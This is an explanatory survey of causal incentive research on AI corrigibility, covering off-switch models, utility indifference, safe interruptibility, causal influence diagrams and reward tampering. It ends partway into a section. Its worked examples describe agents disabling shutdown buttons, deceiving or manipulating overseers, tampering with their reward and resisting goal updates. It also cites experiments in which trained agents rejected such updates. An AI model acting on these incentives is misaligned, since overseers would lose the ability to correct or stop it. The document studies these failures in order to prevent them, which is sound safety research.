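# What causal incentive research has contributed to corrigibility and where it stalled

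## What corrigibility demands, and what was missing before 2019

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by its overseers and does not manipulate them. The term dates from 2015. For the next few years, research on corrigibility consisted of a few separate proposals, mostly short mathematical treatments of an agent with an off switch. Causal incentive research began in 2019, mostly at the AI company DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and tries to describe such problems in a common framework. Its main tool is a diagram of causes and effects that often shows whether an agent gains by interfering with its overseers.

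### Why an agent would avoid its off switch

An agent can have a reason to resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. An agent that maximises expected utility assigns a number, the utility, to every outcome and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. If utility comes from something the agent brings about over time, such as boxes moved or problems solved, more of it usually accrues while the agent is running. Shutdown then reduces utility, so making shutdown less likely raises expected utility. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version of this argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent also has a reason to resist a change of goals, because a future in which it pursues some other goal scores badly by the goal it has now.

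Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, made the argument exact with a three-step model in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. As an invented example, suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down, and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent can cut the chance of a press to one in ten by misleading them, but its utility from running then falls to 9. Its expected utility is 5 if it is honest and 8.1 if it misleads them.

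Rewarding the agent for shutting down works only if the reward is neither too small nor too large. With these numbers, the agent still gains from the deception if the reward is below 7.75. If it can also raise the chance of a press to nine in ten for the same loss of utility, then above 10.25 it gains by provoking the programmers into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something harmful. The safe range shrinks towards exactly 10 as the utility lost by manipulating falls. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalised the shutdown-resistance results to a much wider class of decision problems, in which the agent sees only part of the state of the world and can also overwrite its own reward.

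Soares and colleagues require at least four things of a corrigible system. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures when they break, or at least report the breakage. The fourth requirement, which proved hard to meet, is that it preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems, so any agents it creates must also be corrigible.

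They also wanted an agent to have no incentive to resist, not merely to refrain from resisting, and the later causal work adopted this standard. For this reason they distrusted penalties for deception. A penalised agent that still stands to gain by misleading people has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover.

### Utility indifference

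The oldest of the proposals imagines a person with a detonator watching an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. An ordinary maximiser would try to interfere with the detonator. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposes adjusting the AI's utility function so that worlds where the explosives go off have the same average utility as worlds with the same history where they do not. The adjustment subtracts the average utility of the first set of worlds and adds that of the second. It works even if nobody understands the rest of the AI's goals.

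Soares and colleagues applied this idea to the shutdown button. Let N be the agent's normal utility, S a utility that rewards shutting down, and *a* the agent's first action. After a press the agent receives S plus a compensating term:

f(*a*) = E[N | no press, *a*] − E[S | press, *a*]

Here E is the expected value, conditional on what follows the bar. The term gives both branches the same expected value, whatever the agent does first. They proved that such an agent shuts down after a press and will not give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press.

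The same theorem implies the first failure, which is that the scheme does not meet the fourth demand at all. An agent writing software for heavy construction machinery, for example, will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command, because the compensation grows to cover whatever utility it would lose under S if they disobeyed.

A coin toss shows the second failure. The agent gets 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5. Suppose it can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The coin then lands heads in every world without a press, so E[N | no press] rises to 10 and the agent builds the arm. This is managing the news. The agent arranges for a press to follow every bad outcome, and then scores as if the bad outcomes had gone away. Soares and colleagues thought that using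 counterfactual reasoning instead of conditional probabilities might fix this, but left the idea to future work. They saw no similar fix for the machinery problem. Armstrong had already warned that maintaining indifference in an AI that improves itself would require great care.

### Safe interruptibility

In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* extended the question to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The paper describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go outside.

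"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour, as if the agent had decided to act differently, rather than as part of the world. Under its definition, an agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its choices approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The probability that an interruption takes effect has to start below one and rise towards it, because an agent that people always stop at the same point never learns what happens after that point.

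Whether a learner passes depends on its update rule. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, passes because it values an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so forced actions have no lasting effect on what it learns. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, fails because it uses the action that actually follows, even if that action was forced. A small change fixes this by making Sarsa update with an action drawn from its own policy during an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong also proved the property for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every computable deterministic environment, and offered this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

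This counterexample is narrower than it sounds. The two researchers assumed that the designers had written a correct reward function, whereas the 2015 paper was about agents with a wrong one. An agent that plans as if nobody will interrupt it again also has no reason to keep its button working. The researchers left open whether every learning algorithm can acquire the property, and how to handle interruptions announced in advance, which the agent should prepare for.

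### The off-switch game

Another approach leaves the agent unsure of its own objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot has to infer this from the human's actions.

The off-switch game is a small case of this. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose its action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot believes its action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 4, while waiting has an expected value of 7, because a rational human will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational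 human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot leaves the off switch alone because the human's decision gives it information about its own goal.

This is an advance on indifference, since the agent has a positive reason to accept shutdown. That reason depends on the human's competence and the robot's doubt. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences, and suspects that the human sometimes errs, does better by bypassing the switch. That seems right in the paper's example, a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds, in a newer model, that a robot dealing with a human of bounded rationality will leave the switch alone only if the robot is uncertain. But making a robot more uncertain than its evidence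 warrants also makes it less useful. And in the original game, the switch is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

The most damaging criticism came from Carey (2017). *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines what happens in the cooperative game (CIRL) if the programmers make a mistake. In one example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In one game out of ten, a sign error makes the robot compute 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot then calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so nothing the human tells it about θ, including an instruction to shut down, can change its choice. As a result, the human loses 50 in 5% of games. These losses average 2.5 per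 game, more than the 2 that the human can gain at best.

Hard-coding the robot to obey the instruction brings the human's expected result back up to 0.9, until the robot finds a route that avoids the place where the button works. Carey adds that, with trivial changes to the example, a wrong prior (wrong starting probabilities for what the human values) causes the same problem. The theorems about deference assume that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct given its evidence. But people want a shutdown button for when other assurances have failed, and a proof that assumes they have held does not cover those cases.

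### Results that nobody could compare

By the end of 2018 there were three families of results, but no good way to tell which came closest to meeting the four demands. The indifference theorem concerns how much utility an agent will sacrifice to influence a button. Safe interruptibility concerns a learner's long-run behavior, and the off-switch theorem gives the value of waiting for someone else's decision. The three proofs together do not show whether a safely interruptible agent would build disobedient subagents, because the definition of safe interruptibility does not mention subagents.

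Soares and colleagues' model also leaves out the human's own utility, so it cannot show whether a given shutdown benefits anyone. The off-switch game includes that utility, but its robot has only three moves, and its human is either rational or rational with some noise.

To compare proposals, researchers had to rebuild a rival's idea in their own notation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues obtained something analogous to the indifference results by replacing the human in their model with a random event. Carey reconstructed utility indifference inside the cooperative game, but called that version very naive. Such reconstructions are useful, but they may fail where the original proposals would not. Carey and Everitt (2023) wrote in *Human Control* that the field had lacked a clear definition of corrigibility and that its proposals had been hard to compare. They first formally tested the older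 schemes side by side in that paper.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Researchers settled on the causal influence diagram (CID) as their common notation. A CID is a causal graph in which some nodes are an agent's decisions and some are what it maximises. It descends from the influence diagrams that Howard and Matheson introduced in 1984, which Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) credit in their conference tutorial, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*. In the tutorial's first example, it may rain, and an agent that aims for green grass decides whether to run the sprinkler.

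```
Rain (chance) - - - - - - -> Sprinkler (decision)
      \                            |
       \                           v
        +------------------> Green grass (utility)
```

Rain is a chance node, or structure node, which is a variable that the agent does not set directly. The sprinkler is a decision node, usually drawn as a rectangle. The grass is a utility node, often drawn as an octagon, and holds the number that the agent maximises. The solid arrows from rain and the sprinkler to the grass are causal, since each can change how green the grass is. The dashed arrow into the decision is an information link, which means that the agent knows whether it is raining when it decides.

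A policy is a rule that assigns a decision to each thing the agent might observe. Say that it rains on 30% of days, and that grass is worth 1 after one watering, 0.5 after two and 0 if it stays dry. Running the sprinkler every day has an expected utility of 0.85, never running it 0.3, and running it only in the rain 0.15. The optimal policy is to run it only on dry days, which gives 1. Without the information link, the agent could not follow this policy, and the best it could achieve would be 0.85.

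The drawing shows only which variables may depend on which, and includes none of those numbers. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) supplies the rest. In the definition Carey and Everitt use, each variable other than a decision has a function that computes it from its parents in the graph and its own background variable. The background variables are independent of one another and follow a probability distribution specified in the model. Decisions have no function until somebody chooses a policy, which turns the SCIM into an ordinary structural causal model of the kind associated with computer scientist Judea Pearl, where the usual causal questions are well defined. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its function with a fixed value and recomputes everything downstream. To ask what would have happened on a particular day, one keeps that day's background values and changes only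 the intervention.

The coin-tossing agent shows why this matters for shutdown. The arm helped the agent because the formula conditioned on the button staying unpressed, and once the arm exists, an unpressed button is evidence of heads. If one instead intervenes to hold the button unpressed, the coin still lands heads half the time with or without the arm, so both options are worth 5 and the agent gains nothing from the arm. The diagram also shows the basic hazard. Where a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision through the overseer's instruction to the agent's utility, there may be an instrumental control incentive on the instruction, meaning that the agent can influence the instruction and gain utility by doing so.

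### The Causal Incentives Working Group

The first papers in this style appeared in 2019, before their authors had a group name. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, Ryan Carey of the institute, the critic of the cooperative game, and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020. Other members came from Oxford and the University of Toronto. The group aimed to study incentive concepts with causal models and apply the results to AI safety. The institute's announcement already listed four papers in AI conferences and journals.

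In a later series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues described a broader goal for the programme, a formal theory of safe AI built on causal foundations. They hoped it would help designers avoid especially risky kinds of agent and help regulators judge what counts as sufficient evidence of safety. By then corrigibility was only part of the programme. The tutorial by Carey and colleagues has one section on human control, alongside others on fairness, manipulation, games between several agents, and how agents generalise to new situations.

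## 2019 to 2021: Reading an agent's incentives from a diagram

Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people choose well. In February 2019, researchers at DeepMind began using them to predict which variables an AI system would benefit from observing or changing. Three papers over the next two years led to definitions of two incentives that bear directly on corrigibility, with rules for identifying them from the diagram's arrows.

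### The first definitions, and why they were too broad

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, defined an observation incentive and an intervention incentive. An agent has an observation incentive for a variable if its best achievable expected utility is higher with an information link from that variable to its decision than without one. It has an intervention incentive on a variable if also being able to choose how that variable depends on its causes would raise its best achievable expected utility. Decision analysts already knew these gains in expected utility as the value of information and the value of control.

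In the paper's main example, an app recommends a calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. Fitness also depends on physical activity, which the app cannot observe. It observes a step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated only from that count. The app has an observation incentive for physical activity and the step count, but not for the estimated distance, which adds no information beyond the step count. It also has an intervention incentive on the tracker's firmware, because better firmware would make the step count more accurate and so improve the advice.

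Everitt and colleagues also considered a system rewarded for answering questions correctly. People act on its answers, so an answer can make itself true. If the system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may pull out and bankrupt it. To prevent this, Armstrong had suggested in 2017 that a coin toss decide whether people read the answer. On heads, they read it, but the reward is zero whatever happens, which removes the arrow from the world to the reward. On tails, nobody reads it and the system is rewarded for accuracy, which removes the arrow from the answer to the world. Either way, the system gains nothing by steering events.

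On tails, however, the system still has an intervention incentive on the state of the world, because it would score better if it could set that state. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that the 2019 definitions overstate the incentives that affect an agent's behaviour, because they include interventions and observations the agent cannot make. Under these definitions, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move can bring that about. A pilot has an observation incentive for altitude even if the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair.

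The 2020 paper instead introduced control incentives and response incentives, which account for what the agent can influence and what can influence it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) then gave the theory its standard form and renamed the control incentive an instrumental control incentive.

### A button that costs 1 to disable

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. The overseer requests shutdown with probability 0.4. Beforehand, the agent can disable the shutdown button, which reduces its reward by 1. If it leaves the button alone, its expected reward is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it disables the button, it always keeps running and receives 10 − 1 = 9.

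```
Request (chance) ------> Button signal (chance) ------> Reward (utility)
                                   ^                           ^
                                   |                           |
                      Disable or leave (decision) -------------+
```

The button signal is on if the overseer requests shutdown and the button works. A path of arrows runs from the decision through the button signal to the reward, so the agent may have an instrumental control incentive on the signal. The arrow directly from the decision to the reward represents the cost.

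Formally, a variable X carries an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision *d* such that

E[U(X(*d*)) | *o*] ≠ E[U | *o*]

Here *o* is what the agent observes before it decides, and X(*d*) is the value that X would take if the decision were *d*. U(X(*d*)) is the utility if X took that value but the agent's actual decision stayed the same. The formula isolates the part of the decision's effect on utility that passes through X.

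In the example, the only optimal policy is to disable the button. Suppose the agent does so and loses the 1 unit of reward that this takes, but the signal behaves as if the agent had left the button alone. The expected reward is then 6 − 1 = 5 instead of 9. Because the two values differ, the signal carries an instrumental control incentive, and the agent gains that difference of 4 through the button.

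There is no such incentive on the request itself, because the agent in this model cannot affect whether the overseer asks. Under the 2019 definition there would still have been one, since an agent that could prevent requests would earn 10 instead of 9. If the agent could also talk the overseer out of asking, the diagram would need an arrow from the decision to the request, and there could then be an incentive on the request too.

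Raising the penalty for disabling the button does not remove the incentive. With a penalty of 5, disabling it yields only 5, so the agent leaves it alone and earns 6. But if the signal behaved as if the agent had disabled the button, without the penalty, the reward would rise from 6 to 10. The agent would therefore resume tampering if it found a method that reduced its reward by less than 4. The standard that Soares and colleagues set requires more than refraining from tampering.

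Under the graphical criterion, a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows) leads from the decision through X to a utility node. Russell worried that an advanced system would manipulate its objective or its overseer to obtain reward. Everitt and colleagues restated this worry as an instrumental control incentive on the objective or the overseer's behaviour.

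An instrumental control incentive is close to the everyday idea of trying to influence something. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, compares it with formal definitions of intention and proves that the same graphical criterion applies to both. But intention depends on the agent's model of the world, which may be wrong. An agent that mistakes a dummy switch for its off switch may intend to disable shutdown by breaking the dummy, although the real system contains no such incentive. Instrumental control incentives also exclude side effects, which a later concept, the impact incentive, includes.

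### When an agent has reason to respond

Corrigibility also requires influence in the other direction, from the overseer to the agent. A policy responds to a variable X if some intervention on X would change the agent's decision in at least one situation. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Everitt and colleagues point out that this incentive may be desirable for a shutdown button, so that a system shuts down when somebody asks it to.

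For a response incentive to exist, changes in X must be able to reach the agent, and the agent must have a use for what reaches it. The graphical criterion tests the second condition with a standard tool called d-separation. Information can travel between two variables along a path of arrows, with or against their direction. The path is blocked if the agent knows a variable in the middle of a chain or a common cause, but knowing a common effect opens it. For example, once a homeowner knows the burglar alarm has gone off, news of a small earthquake makes a burglary less likely, although earthquakes do not prevent burglaries. Two variables are d-separated if no path between them is open.

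An information link is nonrequisite, meaning the agent does not need it, if the observed variable is d-separated from every utility node the decision can affect, given the decision and the agent's other observations. A diagram with one decision allows a response incentive on X if and only if a directed path from X to the decision remains after all nonrequisite links are deleted.

Suppose an agent receives a shutdown request and then decides whether to stop, earning a reward of 10 if it runs and 0 if it stops. Given the decision, the request provides no further information about the reward, so the link from the request to the decision is nonrequisite. Removing that link leaves no path from the request to the decision. Some optimal policy therefore ignores the request, whatever the rewards for running and stopping.

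The result can change if the overseer knows something the agent does not. Suppose running is worth 10 to the agent with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the overseer requests shutdown in exactly the bad cases. Always running then yields 2 on average, always stopping yields 0, and obeying yields 6. In the diagram, the hidden danger has arrows to both the request and the reward, which makes the link from the request useful. Every optimal policy now responds to the request and, through it, to a danger the agent cannot observe. The agent defers for the same reason in the off-switch game.

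But an agent can respond to a shutdown request without obeying it. In the button example, if the agent learns of the request before it chooses whether to disable the button, its only optimal policy is to disable the button when the overseer wants a shutdown and leave it alone otherwise, which yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. The request therefore carries a response incentive, even though the agent uses it to prevent the shutdown.

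### What the arrows can prove

Everitt and colleagues proved both criteria sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. A criterion is sound if any incentive it rules out for a diagram is absent from every structural causal influence model with that diagram, whatever the model's functions and probabilities. It is complete if any incentive it doesn't rule out is present in at least one of those models.

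The soundness proof for instrumental control incentives considers what happens when a directed path is missing. Without one from the decision to X, changing the decision doesn't affect X, and without one from X to the utility, changing X doesn't affect the utility. In either case U(X(*d*)) equals U, so there is no instrumental control incentive on X.

Completeness can be proved by constructing an example for any diagram that has the path. Each variable on the path is 0 or 1 and copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The agent does best by choosing 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under a choice of 0, the utility would fall to 0, so the incentive exists in this model.

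Response incentives need a more careful example, because the agent must have a use for its observation. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen attempted a related proof in 1999, but they assumed that information about utility always has value. It has none if the best decision stays the same whatever the agent learns. In the later proofs, the agent receives 1 for naming the side on which a fair coin has landed, so it expects 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 if it doesn't. If the connection runs through a common effect, that effect records only whether two coins differ, and the agent needs its observation to decode it.

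Even a complete criterion cannot show that an incentive is present. For example, the earlier agent could disable its button by giving up 1 unit of reward. If it also receives 10 units for shutting down, as it would under utility indifference, it earns 10 whether or not the signal gets through. It then gains nothing by controlling the button, so it has no instrumental control incentive. The diagram is unchanged, including the path from the decision through the signal to the reward, because the safe and unsafe agents differ only in their reward values, which the diagram leaves out.

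It is unclear how often a diagram allows an incentive that the agent doesn't have. In 1995, Christopher Meek proved that variables with an open path between them are dependent under almost all probability distributions. Everitt and colleagues thought in 2019 that this result could probably be adapted to incentives, but Carey's thesis still lists this as future work five years later. The arrows also don't show how strong an incentive is, so a reward of 10 for staying on looks the same as a reward of 0.01.

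For corrigibility, a designer wants the agent to have no instrumental control incentive on the shutdown signal, which a diagram can sometimes guarantee. The designer also wants the agent to have a response incentive on the signal. This limitation matters more there, because a diagram can't guarantee a response incentive and can only reveal designs in which the agent has no use for the signal.

A guarantee also depends on the diagram being correct. Designers often know the relevant arrows because they chose the agent's inputs and objective, but an arrow they have overlooked can invalidate the result. Carey and colleagues add that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as its proxy. An agent with no incentive to control its off switch might still have an incentive to keep the door locked, which would stop the overseer from reaching the switch. The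 theory also assumes that agents act optimally, which is almost always unrealistic. The 2019 paper defends this assumption by arguing that systems approach rational behaviour as they become more intelligent.

### Why shutdown needs two decisions

The definitions and proofs of 2020 and 2021 cover an agent that decides once. That is enough for a classifier, or for a recommender that makes a single choice, but not for shutdown, where an agent can make decisions both before and after it is asked to stop. Carey's thesis describes a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can shape the conversation so that the person does not ask it to stop, and if the person asks anyway, it can open a new chat window and carry on.

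One way around this is to treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, as Everitt and colleagues suggest for agents that act step by step in an environment. One can still look for an instrumental control incentive on the request. But the request now comes after the decision, so no arrow can lead from it to the decision, and the definition of a response incentive no longer applies.

Another way is to study each decision separately while holding the others fixed, but the incentives at one decision can depend on what the agent does at another. The thesis illustrates this with a lock that has two dials and opens at 9-9. An agent that has set the first dial to 9 has an instrumental control incentive on the position of the second, but an agent that has set it to 8 does not, because the lock stays shut whatever it does next. Similarly, if a chatbot has already talked its user out of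 asking for shutdown, there will be no shutdown request for it to disobey.

Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of each incentive, according to whether it exists under every policy for the other decisions, every optimal policy, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy. The old single-decision criteria can still rule out all four versions at once. The test turns every other decision into a chance node and applies the criterion for that incentive. If the criterion rules out the incentive, none of the four versions can exist. But the test allows the other decisions to follow any policy, so it can fail to rule out an incentive that would not exist if those decisions were made optimally.

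### How far the extension has got

The 2019 paper announced a second part on several decisions and several agents. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gave the first complete criterion for diagrams with several decisions. It covers only the value of information, and only in soluble diagrams. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the agent can choose each one well without knowing what rules it followed earlier. This is always true for an agent that remembers everything, and it can also be true for one that forgets, provided that what it forgets is no longer useful.

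The criterion dates from 2000, when Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen proved it sound. To apply it, one deletes a nonrequisite information link, checks whether the deletion has made any other link nonrequisite, and repeats until no nonrequisite links remain. An observation whose link is deleted has no value to the agent. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse, that each remaining link from a chance node has value under some choice of probabilities.

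The coin example from the single-decision proof is not enough here. If the agent can also see the coin at a later decision, it can name the right side then and has no need to see the coin at the earlier one. The new proof therefore adds a second task at the later decision. There is a hidden string of bits, and the earlier decision determines which bit the agent sees at the later one. The agent must then report a position and the bit at that position. It can be sure only of the bit it saw, so its report reveals the earlier decision, and the utility can depend on whether that decision matched the coin. The agent can score the full 2 points if it sees the coin at the earlier decision, but must score less otherwise. For longer chains of decisions, the proof nests such tasks inside one another.

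Van Merwijk and colleagues applied the result to an AI that receives suggested actions from a human at every step, and to the cooperative game from which the off-switch game was derived. In both, the human's action can be worth observing, which supports the earlier claim that such systems have a reason to learn from people. They also added the criterion to PyCID, a free software library for these diagrams.

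The theorem does not apply to an agent's memory of its own past decisions. Suppose an agent makes two choices and earns a reward if they match. The criterion keeps the link from the first choice to the second, but the memory is worthless because the agent can plan to choose "left" both times. Van Merwijk and colleagues also left instrumental control incentives and response incentives to future work, though an analysis of corrigibility needs both.

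Insoluble diagrams are harder still. They arise, for instance, when two decisions affect the same utility and neither has access to the other's information. The strongest known criterion for them comes from a 2020 paper by Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim, but nobody had shown whether it was complete. This matters for oversight because some optimal policy ignores a corrective instruction if no chain of arrows carries the instruction to the agent through an observation that the agent needs. A complete criterion would identify every diagram in which the arrows alone allow this conclusion.

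*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024), which is also a chapter of the thesis, settled part of the question by proving that one of the conditions in the 2020 criterion is necessary. For a wide class of diagrams that violate this condition, the observation can have value. In the paper's simplest case, one decision sees a fair coin, a second decision sees only the first, and the agent earns 1 if the second matches the coin. The first decision can report the coin to the second, and the agent then earns 1 every time. If the second decision cannot see the first, the agent earns 0.5 on average. No earlier criterion could determine whether seeing the first decision might be useful here.

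This approach has not yet worked for the remaining conditions. To prove that an observation can matter, one must construct a model in which the agent does worse without it, but the construction can fail if other decisions pass the missing information along. In one diagram, Carey and colleagues avoid this by hiding or blurring every other trace of the observation. The agent can then achieve an expected utility of 10.99 with the observation and at most 10.95 without it.

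When Carey and colleagues add two more decisions to the diagram, the construction fails. The agent can superimpose the hidden value on the information those two decisions already carry, then recover it by comparing them. It then earns the maximum of 11 without the original observation. A different model might still show that the observation can matter in this diagram, or the observation might be worthless whatever the probabilities are. They could not determine which, and concluded that a complete criterion would require new insights.

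## 2019 to 2021: Reward tampering and the comparison of oversight schemes

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, August 2019) examined when an agent that learns from rewards gains by interfering with its own reward, and which changes to its objective remove that gain. It analysed these agents by tracing paths through their diagrams. The complete criteria for instrumental control and response incentives did not yet exist, and they cover only one decision, while these agents make many. The paper gave the programme its first direct result on corrigibility. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues published a revised version in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2021.

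The paper distinguishes reward tampering from reward gaming. An agent games its reward if it exploits a mistake in the reward function, as a boat-racing program did when it circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. It tampers if it changes the process that produces the reward. For instance, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and an agent could use this bug to rewrite its score.

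Reward tampering matters for corrigibility because users often correct a learning agent by changing its reward. A measure that stops the agent from altering its reward function may also affect whether the agent lets the user alter that function. Everitt and Hutter adapted the requirements of Soares and colleagues to this case. They call an agent weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has an incentive to preserve the user's ability to make updates and to avoid changes that would be hard to reverse if the user later objected.

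These definitions cover corrections to the objective but not shutdown. But an agent that could gain by tampering may also gain by staying on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the mere possibility of tampering later would give an agent reason to avoid shutdown and to hide its plans until it could carry them out.

### Rocks, diamonds and two switches

The paper's running example is a gridworld, a board of squares on which the agent moves one step at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there but not rocks, so at each step the reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. Two squares hold the weights in this formula, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Whenever the agent stands on one of these squares, that weight changes sign. The two squares represent a program that calculates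 a robot's reward and runs on a machine the robot can reach.

A standard agent gets the most reward by stepping on the rock square and then filling the goal area with both rocks and diamonds. Stepping on the square raises the combined reward for one rock and one diamond from 0 to 2, although the user is no better off.

```
Action now ------> Board later -------------> Reward later
     \                                            ^
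      \                                           |
       +---------> Reward function later ---------+
```

The user intends the agent to earn reward along the upper path, by changing the board. Everitt and Hutter looked for objectives that remove the lower path, which is the tampering route. They did not expect locks or encryption to be enough, because a sufficiently capable agent might find a way around them.

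### Judging the future by today's reward function

Their main remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, in which the agent judges future outcomes by the reward function in force now. Let S_k be the state of the board at a later time *k*, and let Θ_k be the weights at that time. When a standard agent chooses an action at time *t*, it maximises the sum of

R(S_k; Θ_k)

over the remaining steps. A current-reward-function agent instead maximises the sum of

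R(S_k; Θ_t)

Only the subscript on the weights differs. With this change, a plan to flip the rock weight and then collect rocks scores badly, because the agent still counts each rock as −1. The agent would score more if today's weights were different, but those are already fixed when it acts.

Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The idea requires what they call query access, the ability to look up the reward for a state without visiting it. Learning to predict reward from experience is not a safe substitute, because an agent that has wandered over the switches a few times may learn that rocks give high reward afterwards, and then plan to flip the switch.

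In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter ran a small experiment on a board modelled on the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which the player can push around the words that set the rules. The standard agent pushed the word "reward" so that rocks counted instead of diamonds, and received more reward. The current-reward-function agent left the word alone and collected more diamonds. It had learned separate estimates for rocks and diamonds, and it maximised whichever one the words on the board currently specified.

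The experiment also shows that the designer has to decide beforehand what counts as tampering. Pushing words is a normal way to play Baba Is You, and it counts as tampering in the experiment only because the researchers treated the word as part of the reward function and the rocks as part of the task.

### Protecting the reward function from the user

Removing the incentive to rewrite the reward function can leave an incentive to preserve it. The agent chooses each action using the reward function it has at the time, so changing that function changes what it will do later. Suppose the agent expects to deliver five more diamonds if nothing changes, and none if the user switches its objective to rocks. An agent that takes this into account gains five diamonds under its current reward function by preventing the switch.

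Everitt and Hutter call this agent TI-aware, where TI stands for time inconsistency, the conflict between the agent's current aims and its later ones. In the diagram, a path leads from its present action to the later reward function, then through its later action and the board to the reward as measured by its current reward function. The TI-aware agent therefore has reason to avoid the switches, which protects it against accidents, but it also has reason to keep the user away from them.

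In another version of the board, an expert who knows what the user wants and a fool who approves of everything both chase the agent to give it feedback. The aware agent tries to keep whatever objective it currently has, so at first it runs from both. If the expert catches it first and changes its objective, it then runs only from the fool. If the fool catches it first, it then runs only from the expert.

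Agents can learn this kind of resistance in training. In one simulated fruit-gathering environment from *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a standard agent rejected changes to its goal about 95% of the time. After the researchers transformed the goal to make the agent accept updates, it accepted them about 98% of the time.

### Ignoring future changes

The other option is for the agent to plan as if all its future actions will serve today's reward function. Everitt and Hutter call such an agent TI-unaware. In the earlier example, it expects to deliver five more diamonds whether or not the user updates its objective, so it gains nothing by preventing the update.

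The unaware agent is wrong about its own future, so the analysis needs one diagram for what will happen and another for what the agent assumes. The later reward function will in fact affect the later action, but the agent assumes that action will optimize today's reward function. In the agent's diagram, the information link from the later reward function to the later action is therefore nonrequisite. Deleting the link leaves no path through the later reward function to today's measure of reward, which makes the agent weakly corrigible.

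The agent is also careless. If the shortest route to a diamond crosses the switches that reverse its objective, it walks over them and then pursues the reversed objective. It has no reason to repair a broken link to the user either. Everitt and Hutter add the example of a diamond-making process that nobody can stop once it has started. The agent can predict that the user will want no more than a million diamonds, and that the user will try to change the agent's objective when there are enough. It starts the process anyway, because its current reward function counts every diamond. Utility indifference has much the same flaw.

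A designer could add a penalty for stepping on the switches or starting irreversible processes. Everitt and Hutter acknowledged that it is an open question whether anyone can specify such penalties reliably outside a toy environment. They also suggested that some standard learning algorithms may be naturally aware and others naturally unaware. Later experiments on interruption examined this suggestion.

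### Three assumptions about the reward function

The result for the unaware agent assumes that its reward function is private, uninformative and state-based. These are strong assumptions, and the agent can regain an incentive to tamper if any of them fails.

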